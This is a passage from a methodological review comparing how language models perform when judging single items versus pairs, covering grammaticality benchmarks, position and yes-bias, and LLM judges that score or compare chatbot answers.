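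This lack of variety can hide a reading that some experts accept. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules left the interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models gave grades in or near the majority's range. A tester who picks the model that agrees most with the examiners will therefore tend to get one that follows the majority reading. The grades don't show whether the models would have accepted the minority reading as possible, since each grade depends on the reading the model applied.

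## Grammaticality judgements of single sentences and of pairs

Research on grammar provides the closest controlled comparison of the two formats, because researchers have tested the same models on the same sentences alone and in pairs. Much of what they learned about scoring applies to readings, but the materials differ in two ways. A reading is right or wrong only for a particular text, whereas "Every child have studied" is wrong in any context. Two readings also differ in meaning by definition, whereas the two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair mean nearly the same thing.

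### One set of sentences, two formats

Most of the English sentences in this work come from three datasets. CoLA labels single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers usually train a classifier on it before testing, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the language model and how much from the classifier's training. BLiMP consists of 67,000 minimal pairs, 1,000 for each of 67 constructions, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". Software generated these sentences, so some are grammatical but make no sense. SyntaxGym is much smaller and uses handwritten items to avoid implausible sentences.

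In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy used 345 pairs from 23 SyntaxGym test suites (15 per suite) and 390 pairs from 13 BLiMP categories (30 per category). They tested three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

Hu and Levy scored the single-sentence judgements by balanced accuracy. For the choices between two sentences, they averaged the results over both sentence orders. Both experiments used three kinds of prompt: a short question, an instruction addressed to "a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer.

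Every model above chance did better with pairs, but the scoring rule changed along with the presentation. Hu and Levy had the data to separate the two effects. For another analysis, they calculated the difference in the log-probability of "Yes" between the two sentences of each pair when the model saw them separately. The share of pairs in which this difference favoured the grammatical sentence would be the comparison score for separate presentation, but they used the differences only to see how closely the prompted answers tracked the models' sentence probabilities.

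In that analysis, the correlation between prompted answers and probabilities generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word, and Hu and Levy rank choosing between two sentences as the least similar of their four tasks. Higher accuracy in pairs may therefore not mean that the models made better use of the information in their sentence probabilities.

Some researchers now show models pairs of sentences to avoid yes-bias. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) did so after preliminary tests with single sentences produced too many positive answers. This solves the scoring problem, but the test then can't show whether a model would reject an ungrammatical sentence presented alone.

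### Comparison scoring in both formats

Ide and colleagues scored both formats by comparison, so their results come closer to isolating the effect of presentation. They used all of BLiMP and CLiMP, a Chinese counterpart with 16,000 pairs. The table gives the English results, averaged over five wordings of each prompt. The middle column is an estimate of what each model would have scored without its preference for one letter, based on the signal detection model with equal widths and the share of A answers that Ide and colleagues report.

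| Model | Choosing A or B | A or B, corrected for letter preference | Comparing separate probabilities of Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 77.4% | 78% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 81.9% | 83% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral | 76.5% | 84% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 80.5% | 81% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 | 80.8% | 81% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2-Instruct | 82.5% | 83% | 86.8% |

Mixtral's preference for A can explain nearly all of the difference between its two scores. The other four models that did better with separate sentences had gaps of between 3.5 and 8 points, and letter preference explains less than one point of each. This may be an underestimate, because a model that favoured A under one wording and B under another would look balanced on average. Still, most of the models did worse with the A/B prompt even though it stated that exactly one sentence was acceptable, which the separate prompts did not.

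One possible cause is that the models had trouble connecting the letters to the sentences. Ide and colleagues also tested the models without asking them a question. They put each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and measured the probability of the whole text. Comparing these probabilities within pairs gave 80% to 84% accuracy on BLiMP. In another version, the text contained both sentences and stated that A was acceptable and B was not. They compared its probability under the two ways of assigning the sentences to the letters, and accuracy was only 59% to 72%. A preference for answering with one letter can't explain this drop, because the model didn't choose a letter, but it still had to match the letters to the sentences.

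The best scores in the table are about as good as people's, since a majority vote of 20 crowd workers gets 88.6% on BLiMP. But the models' errors are concentrated in pairs that have the same words in a different order, such as "What reports did Rose hate and James find?" and "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" The models' average accuracy with the two best methods was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the rest. People's accuracy fell much less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. Many ambiguities also depend on how a reader groups the same words, so an average grammar score may overstate how well a model handles those readings.

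A newer study, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), found the opposite effect of presentation. It tested 17 models with between 0.6 and 35 billion parameters on the placement of emphasis. "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Both sentences are fine by themselves, and only the context makes one better. The study used 282 such pairs, each with the emphasis marked in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

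In the forced choice, the models saw each pair in both orders, and Pasternak added up the log-probabilities of the right and wrong letters. In the yes/no version, the models saw one sentence at a time, and a pair counted as correct if

log P(Yes | good) + log P(No | bad) > log P(Yes | bad) + log P(No | good).

Rearranging the terms shows that this rule picks the sentence with the higher ratio of Yes to No, so it ranks the sentences exactly as Ide and colleagues' formula does. Both formats used comparison scoring, and a general preference for Yes or for A could not decide the result.

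Models generally scored higher on forced choice, especially the larger ones. Under the standard signal detection assumptions the two scores should be equal, so the second sentence probably changed the evidence. Pasternak suggests that seeing the sentences side by side makes clear what the question is about. A model that sees only "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" may judge its grammar, which is correct, and overlook the emphasis. The wording may also have contributed, because the forced-choice question asked which sentence was better and the yes/no question asked whether the sentence was acceptable.

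In Ide and colleagues' study, the error is in the sentence itself, so a model can in principle find it without a comparison. That may be why a second sentence helped in one study and not in the other, although the models and prompts also differed. Readings are more like Pasternak's items. "John and Anna are both married" is a good sentence by itself, and a model has to compare it with the text to find anything wrong. A second reading could likewise show the model which feature of the text to check.

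Pasternak also tested the sentences without their context, a control that would work for tests of readings too. Neither sentence should be better without the context, but the larger models still chose the "good" one slightly more often than chance. Some emphases are more natural than others in any context. The scores with context were much higher, so this bias explains only a small part of them.

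In the same study, judgements based on sentence probabilities were above chance for all 17 models and beat prompting in the smaller ones, but forced choice did much better in the larger Gemma 4 models. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unprompted, so any sentence with emphasis is improbable. When random symbols replaced the usual emphasis markers, as in "$:#book#:$", the probabilities lost proportionally more accuracy than forced choice did. The paraphrases that serve as readings are often stilted, so their probabilities could be misleading for the same reason.

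### The dispute over yes-bias

Two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same sentences because they used different methods. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each, and each model judged every sentence ten times. Two of the models, davinci2 and davinci3, were also in Hu and Levy's study. The third was an early version of ChatGPT.

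The models answered Yes about 75% of the time, and none performed above chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The first two columns below are the study's results, and the last two follow from them if the signal detection model holds.

| Model | Answers of Yes | Accuracy | d′ | Accuracy with an unbiased criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.47 | 59% |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.64 | 63% |
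| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.45 | 59% |

A bias towards answering "yes" explains why davinci3 accepted almost everything, but removing it would raise accuracy by only a few points. Even in a forced choice, these values of d′ predict scores of only 62% to 68%, if the evidence for the two sentences is independent. The models' answers to this question contained little information about grammar.

The answers were also inconsistent, with about two of a model's ten answers to a sentence differing from the other eight on average. Dentella and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had no consistent way of processing the sentences. But a model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities will also give mixed answers whenever neither answer is close to certain. If Yes has a probability of 0.8 every time, about two answers in ten will still be No.

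The comparison with people supports the study's conclusion better. Eighty native speakers answered the same question about the same sentences, ten for each phenomenon. They did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones. They also became more accurate and more consistent as the sentences were repeated.

Dentella and colleagues anticipate the objection that the models may not have understood the task. Their best argument is that accepting this objection would make claims of human-like ability untestable, since a defender could dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models. They add that the question was simple and that the models never responded that they couldn't answer it.

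Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, still objected that a speaker can use a rule correctly without being able to state it or knowing the phrase "grammatically correct". They therefore wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the grammatical feature in question, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two versions. The models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which clauses sit inside one another, as in "The cup that the runner who the club hired won was stolen". People also struggled with those sentences, getting 47.1% right.

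More people also called a sentence grammatical when a model assigned it a higher probability relative to its partner, with correlations of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3. This agreement with human judgements matters because some of the original labels were debatable. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the answer key marked as ungrammatical.

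In a separate test, Hu and colleagues kept the single sentences but gave the models the exact instructions that people had received, to answer C for correct and N for not correct. The yes-bias disappeared in every model but davinci2. Davinci3 still scored near chance, which fits the calculation above that its bias hid little information. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the people when scored against the original answer key. A model can therefore do well with single sentences, and the poor results in 2023 were partly due to the models and prompts of that time.

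Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that their critics had replaced an absolute judgement with a relative one. They hold that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that judging it doesn't require a second sentence for comparison. They argue that if probability carries information about grammar, some level of surprise should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in the new data was right only 60% of the time for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as the original yes/no answers.

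Even these figures are inflated, because Leivada and colleagues chose the cut-off using the correct answers. With about 160 sentences, random numbers would reach about 55% this way. Leivada and colleagues also criticise the scoring of the C/N test, which counted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C. That scoring was clearly too lenient, but a single example doesn't show how much it affected the results.

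The near-perfect accuracy on pairs is compatible with the poor accuracy on single sentences judged by a cut-off. An accuracy of 60% at the best cut-off corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5. If the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair correlate at 0.92, the same d′ gives 90% accuracy when the two are compared. Such a high correlation is plausible because the two sentences share nearly all their words.

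Leivada and colleagues are right that success with pairs doesn't show that a model can judge a single sentence. But their cut-off test doesn't settle whether the models know the grammar, because many things besides grammar affect a sentence's probability. The exchange also replaced answers with probabilities and single sentences with pairs at the same time. Comparing the models' separate yes/no answers within the new pairs, as Ide and colleagues did with BLiMP, would have shown how much each change contributed.

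### Why probability ranks pairs but doesn't sort sentences

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why no probability cut-off separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well. A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on whether it is grammatical. GPT-2, an early language model, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people write about one moon far more often than about several, and in this case that difference outweighs the effect of the error.

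In the notation introduced earlier, ε is the probability of an error and K is the number of possible errors. A grammatical sentence g has a higher probability than an unrelated ungrammatical sentence u when

log P(m_g) − log P(m_u) > log ε − log K,

where m_g and m_u are the messages the two sentences express. In a well-matched pair the messages are the same, so the left side is zero. The right side is always negative, and the grammatical sentence wins. If the sentences are unrelated, the left side can be a large negative number, and the ungrammatical sentence can win easily.

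Suppose that an error makes any sentence 1,000 times less probable. The grammatical sentence in every matched pair will then have the higher probability. But the probabilities of different messages vary enormously. If their base-10 logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence will be more probable than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one only 66% of the time. A model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still judge single sentences poorly, whatever probability cut-off is used.

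No probability cut-off can perfectly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long and their probabilities shrink towards zero as they grow. Any ungrammatical sentence with a probability above zero is therefore more probable than infinitely many grammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues checked the account on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As it predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation was weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in probability within pairs also correlated with differences in people's acceptability ratings. In English, this second correlation was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

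Poor separation is therefore not evidence either way about whether a model has grammar. Evidence that it does has to come from the pairs. Models can fail the paired test, as they did on centre embedding, which partly answers the complaint that claims about their ability are unfalsifiable. Hu and colleagues add that identical tests can be unfair if they make extra demands on only one group.

People can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a grammatical one beside it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) suggests that models have information that would let them do this too. The researchers trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations, using ordinary English sentences and deliberately damaged versions of them. The classifier judged grammaticality better than sentence probability did, both on benchmarks written by people and in languages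 other than English. Its scores were only weakly correlated with the probabilities, so it was not simply recovering them from the activations. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, and its success doesn't show that the models use this information when they answer a question.

The same classifier did worse than sentence probability on pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. Two readings of an ambiguous text are more like these pairs than like the pairs used to test grammar. Grammar tests keep the message the same in both sentences, but with two readings the message is what the tester wants to measure. A higher probability for "John and Anna are married to each other" may mean only that people write about couples more often. Hu and colleagues also assume for simplicity that each grammatical sentence has one message, which sets ambiguity aside. Their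 justification for comparing probabilities therefore doesn't extend to two paraphrases of an ambiguous text. Their warning about cut-offs still applies, because a tester who uses one cut-off for the probabilities of unrelated paraphrases will mostly be measuring how common their contents are.

### Forced choices by newer models

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, gave five models 1,184 sentence pairs based on examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote "sentence 1" or "sentence 2" for every pair in 50 separate sessions. An earlier study had collected choices from 307 people on the same materials.

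People chose the sentence that linguists prefer about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Liu and Reiter read this as a tendency to over-accept sentences, but a forced choice can't show that, because the model has to pick exactly one sentence from each pair.

They do not describe swapping the order of the sentences. If the better sentence always came first, a preference for "sentence 1" would have raised the scores, and 50 repetitions would not have revealed this bias. They also report that the prompt's wording made little difference, but the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o under two of the three prompts are identical, which suggests a copying error in at least one of them.

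All five models did worst on binding, the rules about which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. One of the hardest pairs was "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" and the same sentence ending in "herself". The first is correct, because Jack is asking for permission for himself. Liu and Reiter suggest that the models connected the pronoun with Sally, the nearer name. The evidence is limited, since only seven of the roughly 150 constructions involved binding. But these pairs resemble a test of readings more than most grammar items do, because a model has to work out who would be taking care of whom to tell which sentence is right.

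None of these models judged the sentences one at a time, so the results can't show whether they would do better or worse that way. Liu and Reiter cite a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues that tested ChatGPT on the same materials in several formats. ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73% to 95% of the constructions, and was noticeably weaker in the forced choice.

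## Model judges: scoring one answer or comparing two

Developers use model judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several answers and produce training data. They can show the judge one answer at a time or two together, and researchers have tried both formats on thousands of pairs, with conflicting results. Judges that see two answers together detect more of the real differences, but they also give more weight to irrelevant ones, such as a confident tone.

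None of these studies tested readings of ambiguous text. Their results apply most directly when a tester wants to know which of two readings is better, and less directly when the question is whether a reading is possible at all.

### Ties that hid a difference

Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When two answers to the same prompt were of broadly similar quality, GPT-5 gave them the same score 66.5% of the time. The dataset's own quality scores, which served as the reference, tied only 16.1% of the time.

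Landesberg then gave GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers in both formats, allowing ties in the comparison.

| | Ties | Right when not tied | Tie-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer separately | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Comparing the two answers | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared the same answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Guessing would have been right half the time, so these pairs account for roughly three-quarters of the 20-point gain. GPT-5 was right 66.3% of the time when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart, which also suggests that it was responding to the quality of the answers.

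In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful. These easy pairs raise accuracy in both formats, but they don't explain the gain. If GPT-5 got all 500 right in both formats, its gain on the other 6,500 pairs was slightly larger than its overall gain.

The ties arose mainly because GPT-5 gave nearly all the similar answers to a prompt the same few scores. Landesberg largely blames the small number of possible scores, but 20 should be enough. If GPT-5 had used all 20 equally often and independently, two answers would have tied only 5% of the time. In an analysis that held the noise in the scores fixed, limiting them to 20 values lowered tie-adjusted accuracy only from 61.8% to 61.6%.

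GPT-5's assessment of each answer might still have been finer than a single score showed. Averaging several scores is one way to check. In a pilot with 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the information GPT-5 used in the comparisons may therefore not have been available when it scored one answer alone. Five scores may also be too few to reveal a small difference.

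The prompts were also worded differently. Only the comparison prompt included the instruction that ties were "not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". This instruction must account for some of the drop in ties, but it can't explain why GPT-5 usually picked the better answer. The scoring prompt listed accuracy among its criteria, unlike the comparison prompt.

Comparison is less clearly better when there are more than two answers. For sets of four, Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved. A method that always found the best answer would score 100%. These are the results of three tests:

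| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, some of the six possible pairs | 3,741 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5, all six pairs | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, all six pairs | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |

The first test is by far the largest, but almost none of its prompts had a complete set of comparisons. The second is too small to be conclusive. GPT-5 was also far better at scoring answers separately in the second test than in the first, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of pairs compared.

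Some judges give two answers the same score less often than others do. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 tied 24.8% of pairs when scoring answers separately, while four other judges tied 55% to 61%. Comparing the answers directly can break these ties, so the advantage Landesberg found for comparison may be smaller for judges that spread their scores more widely.

### Grading two answers side by side

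*MENLO* isolates the effect of seeing a second answer, because its judges grade both answers without picking a winner. Eight models graded answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and tone. The researchers inferred from the grades which answer each model preferred, if either, and checked the result against human grades.

All eight models agreed with people more often when they graded two answers together. The gains ranged from 10.5 to 18 percentage points, with GPT-4.1's agreement rising from 41.7% to 59.2%. The models' grades also came closer to the human grades. Seeing a second answer can therefore help a judge even when it is free to give both the same grade.

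The second answer may act as a reference point. When the researchers added three graded examples, ranging from poor to good, instead of a second answer, the grades improved but the inferred preferences hardly changed. Detailed marking guidelines raised the main measure of grading accuracy by an average of 4.3 points for single answers, but by only about 1 point for pairs. This suggests that a judge given one answer lacks a clear standard, and that a second answer to the same prompt can largely provide one.

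Part of the gain could come from the reference grades, because the human annotators who gave them also saw the two answers side by side. If seeing a better answer led them to mark the other one down, only a model that saw both could do the same. Human grades of answers seen one at a time would show how much this matters.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar gains when models checked their own work. A model wrote several solutions to a problem and then had to find a correct one. It either rated each solution alone from 1 to 10 or rated two at a time on the same scale, in a tournament that mostly paired solutions with similar results so far.

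With 16 solutions per problem, the tournament raised accuracy on a set of programming contest problems from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On problems from a mathematics competition, the gains were 10 and 6.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight proposed fixes for each of 300 real software bugs. It picked a working fix for 33.3% of the bugs with the tournament and 28.3% with single ratings.

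Singh and colleagues give two examples of how single ratings go wrong. In the first, the model gave 12 of 16 solutions the top score and selected one that was too slow. They call this score saturation, and a finer scale might have prevented it. In the second, the model rated the only correct solution 8 when it appeared alone and gave a wrong solution 10, but the correct one won the tournament.

Changing the cut-off could not have fixed the second mistake, because the two scores were in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues suggest that contrast makes errors easier to see. For instance, if two programs treat the same input differently, a judge can use the disagreement to find which step to check, a hint that isn't available when reading only one program. Pasternak proposed a similar explanation for the results on emphasis.

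However, the model also rated each solution more often in the tournament, six times on average (48 comparisons among 16 solutions) instead of once. Averaging six separate ratings of each solution on its own would also reduce noise and break ties. When Singh and colleagues gave both methods the same number of model calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct got about 45% of programming problems right with the tournament and 33% with single ratings. But the single-rating method used its extra calls to write more solutions, not to rate the same ones again. The comparison therefore shows which method uses a fixed number of calls better, but not how much seeing a second solution helped the model judge.

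How the pairs were selected also contributed. On one benchmark, GPT-OSS-20B scored 76.3% with the tournament and 72.5% when it compared random pairs. MENLO's results are better evidence for the effect of seeing a second answer, because they don't depend on a tournament.

A model trained to rate single solutions still scored lower than one trained to rate pairs. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write solutions and rate them one at a time, and another to write solutions and rate them in pairs. On one programming benchmark, the first copy scored 47.4% and the second 53.9%. The second copy also wrote better solutions on some benchmarks, so not all of this difference comes from better judging.

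### Style changes and misleading answers

A second answer can also draw a judge's attention to a difference that shouldn't count. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. For each pair of answers, they recorded which one the judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering, with instructions to keep its facts and any mistakes unchanged. They counted the preference as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

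They also built a test in which the right verdict was a tie. Both answers followed the same three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, but they differed in style. The prompt told the judge to consider only whether the answers followed the instructions. When comparing the two, the judge could also call them equally good.

| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips in separate scores | Ties on equal answers when comparing | Ties on equal answers in separate scores |
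|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The larger models resisted the style changes no better than the smaller ones. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is more robust, but the first two columns of results are weak evidence for this. The experiment had no control in which the other model rewrote an answer without changing its style, and if a judge's original preference was slight, almost any rewriting might have reversed it. Some of the rewritten answers may also have been better, since MT-Bench has no objective standard that excludes tone.

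A coarse scale can hide the same bias. Suppose a judge values one answer at 6.2 and another at 6.0, and an assertive tone raises the second to 6.3. In a comparison, the judge now picks the second answer. If it instead scores each answer in whole numbers, both get a 6 with or without the assertive tone.

Rounding probably affected the tie rates in the table too. Tripathi and colleagues describe calculating each score as an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability the judge gave each number. Two different texts would almost never get exactly the same average. Since the tie rates are high, the researchers presumably rounded the averages, or used the single most likely number, before looking for ties. Without this step, the scores might have shown a small but consistent preference for one style.

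Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues provides better evidence that separate scoring is robust. They paired an answer that followed all three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or three of them. The two larger judges usually ranked the answers correctly, whether they compared them or scored them separately. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, accuracy in comparisons fell sharply if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring remained about as accurate as before. Insensitivity to quality cannot explain this, because a judge was correct only if it gave the better answer a higher score. The experiment covered only one style and one kind of mistake.

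Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each answer has one fixed score. Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. A tester with three or more candidate readings would need a rule for handling these cycles.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested judges on both ordinary and deliberately misleading answers. The misleading set, LLMBar-Adversarial, has 319 pairs. In each, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks impressive but departs from it. For example, one instruction is to give an example of artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, while the misleading one lists many uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields.

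The table shows how often each judge agreed with people. MT-Bench and RewardBench-Chat both contain ordinary answers.

| Judge | Misleading: separate | Misleading: comparing | MT-Bench: separate | MT-Bench: comparing | RewardBench: separate | RewardBench: comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% | 92% | 96% |
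| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% | 90% | 94% |

All four judges did better at comparing ordinary answers than at scoring them separately, but the reverse was true for misleading answers. A fifth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with separate scoring on both MT-Bench and the misleading set. Its exact result on the misleading set is uncertain because Jeong and colleagues report its comparison accuracy as 48.6% in one place and 61.4% in another.

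The scoring method could have produced part of this pattern. On MT-Bench, the judges gave whole-number scores, which often tie. On the misleading answers, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted averages, which almost never tie. RewardBench-Chat helps to separate the effect of the scoring method from that of the kind of answer, because it has ordinary answers and was also scored with weighted averages. Comparison still did better there, by 4 to 12 points. The whole-number scores may have widened the gap on MT-Bench, but the kind of answer also matters.

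GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36% on the misleading answers, well below chance. Like Gemma3-1B on the Chinese sentence pairs, it must have detected a difference between the two options and usually chosen the wrong one. The same could happen with readings if the wrong paraphrase sounded more natural or gave more detail.

Jeong and colleagues also asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. In 64 of the 100 wrong choices they examined, the judge had accurately described what was wrong with the answer it picked.

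The 2024 version of *The Comparative Trap* gives accuracy figures for this analysis that match those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the finding may not apply to stronger judges. Two of the paper's authors assessed the explanations themselves. A judge that lists several flaws in every answer will sometimes include the important one by chance. It would help to know how often the judge described the same kind of flaw when it chose correctly, or how often it wrongly attributed that flaw to the better answer.

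### Reasoning about each answer before comparing

Assessing each answer separately before comparing them may help when a judge can identify a flaw but lets an impressive rival answer outweigh it. In PREPAIR, Jeong and colleagues' version of this method, the judge receives the instruction with one answer and writes a short assessment, then does the same for the other answer in a separate prompt. Finally, it receives both answers with both assessments and chooses the better one.

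To find out whether the separate prompts matter, the researchers also had judges write the same two assessments with both answers in view. These are the results on the misleading answers:

| Judge | Plain comparison | Assessments written with both in view | Assessments written separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 38% | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 69% | 78% |
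| GPT-4 | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The three weakest judges gained 10 points or more in accuracy when they wrote an assessment of each answer separately, but writing the assessments together made little difference. The benefit therefore came mainly from keeping the other answer out of view rather than from writing an assessment. Asking for an ordinary explanation before the choice lowered the accuracy of four of the five judges.

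The final decision is still a forced choice in all three columns, so its format alone can't explain why the weaker judges chose so many misleading answers. The way they gathered evidence before the choice must have contributed.

PREPAIR also has drawbacks. On MT-Bench, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.1 points and GPT-4's by 2.6 compared with a plain comparison, and hardly changed the results of the other two judges tested. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did slightly better on the misleading answers when they scored each one separately than with PREPAIR. The method requires an extra model call for each answer, although a tester can reuse an assessment when the same answer appears in several comparisons.

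The judges in this study are all much weaker than the current best models, and GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the method. Newer models that reason at length may assess each answer before comparing them without being told to, so they could benefit even less. But the procedure would be easy to apply to readings. A model could check whether "John and Anna are both married" fits the text, check "John and Anna are married to each other" in a separate prompt, and then choose between them with both assessments available.

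### When a tie is correct

The studies seem to disagree about ties partly because they used different pairs. In Landesberg's data, the reference favoured one answer in about 87% of the pairs that GPT-5's separate scores had tied. In the formatting test by Tripathi and colleagues, the answers in each pair were equally good by design, so every tie was correct.

Which format gives more correct verdicts therefore depends on how many pairs are equal. Suppose a judge performs roughly as these studies found:

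| | Correct on equal pairs | Correct on unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring separately | 88% | 30% |
| Comparing | 5% | 77% |

The 30% comes from assuming that separate scores tie on 60% of unequal pairs and are right on 75% of the rest. The 77% comes from assuming 5% ties and 81% accuracy on the rest. If a tie counts as correct only when the answers are equal, the two formats do equally well when about 36% of the pairs are equal. With fewer equal pairs, comparison does better. The inputs come from different judges and tasks, so the exact figure means little, but a share that large is realistic, since experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs in the translation data described earlier.

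A test of readings can include pairs in which both readings are acceptable and pairs in which only one is. For example, "John and Anna are married" has two acceptable readings on its own but only one in a suitable context. A tester who mixes these items must know which kind each one is before deciding whether a tie counts as an error.

A judge's choice of winner is weak evidence of how much two answers differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict for that task. When the judges rated the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that forced choices can produce unstable winners when a judge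 has little or no preference.

This is limited evidence, from few tasks and two small judges made by the same company. The order of the answers also varied at random between repeats, so position bias could have caused some of the changes. The separate scores averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Some of the small gaps in scores may reflect the same saturation that Singh and colleagues found, in which case the judges had a real preference that the scale could not show.

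The probabilities behind a comparison don't reliably show how close it was either. In Landesberg's test with 490 pairs, when the judge gave the label "A" a probability of at least 0.8, that probability averaged 0.98, but A was the better answer only 61% of the time. When the judge instead wrote down its estimated chance that A was better, its high estimates averaged 0.88 and A was better 76% of the time. The written estimates were still overconfident, but they were a better guide to which choices might be wrong.

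Ties don't explain the whole conflict. The weighted scores that Jeong and colleagues used on misleading answers were fine enough to rank almost every pair, yet still did better than comparison. Separate scoring can therefore protect a judge from a misleading difference even when the scale is fine. In MENLO, by contrast, judges improved just by seeing a second answer, without being forced to choose between the two.

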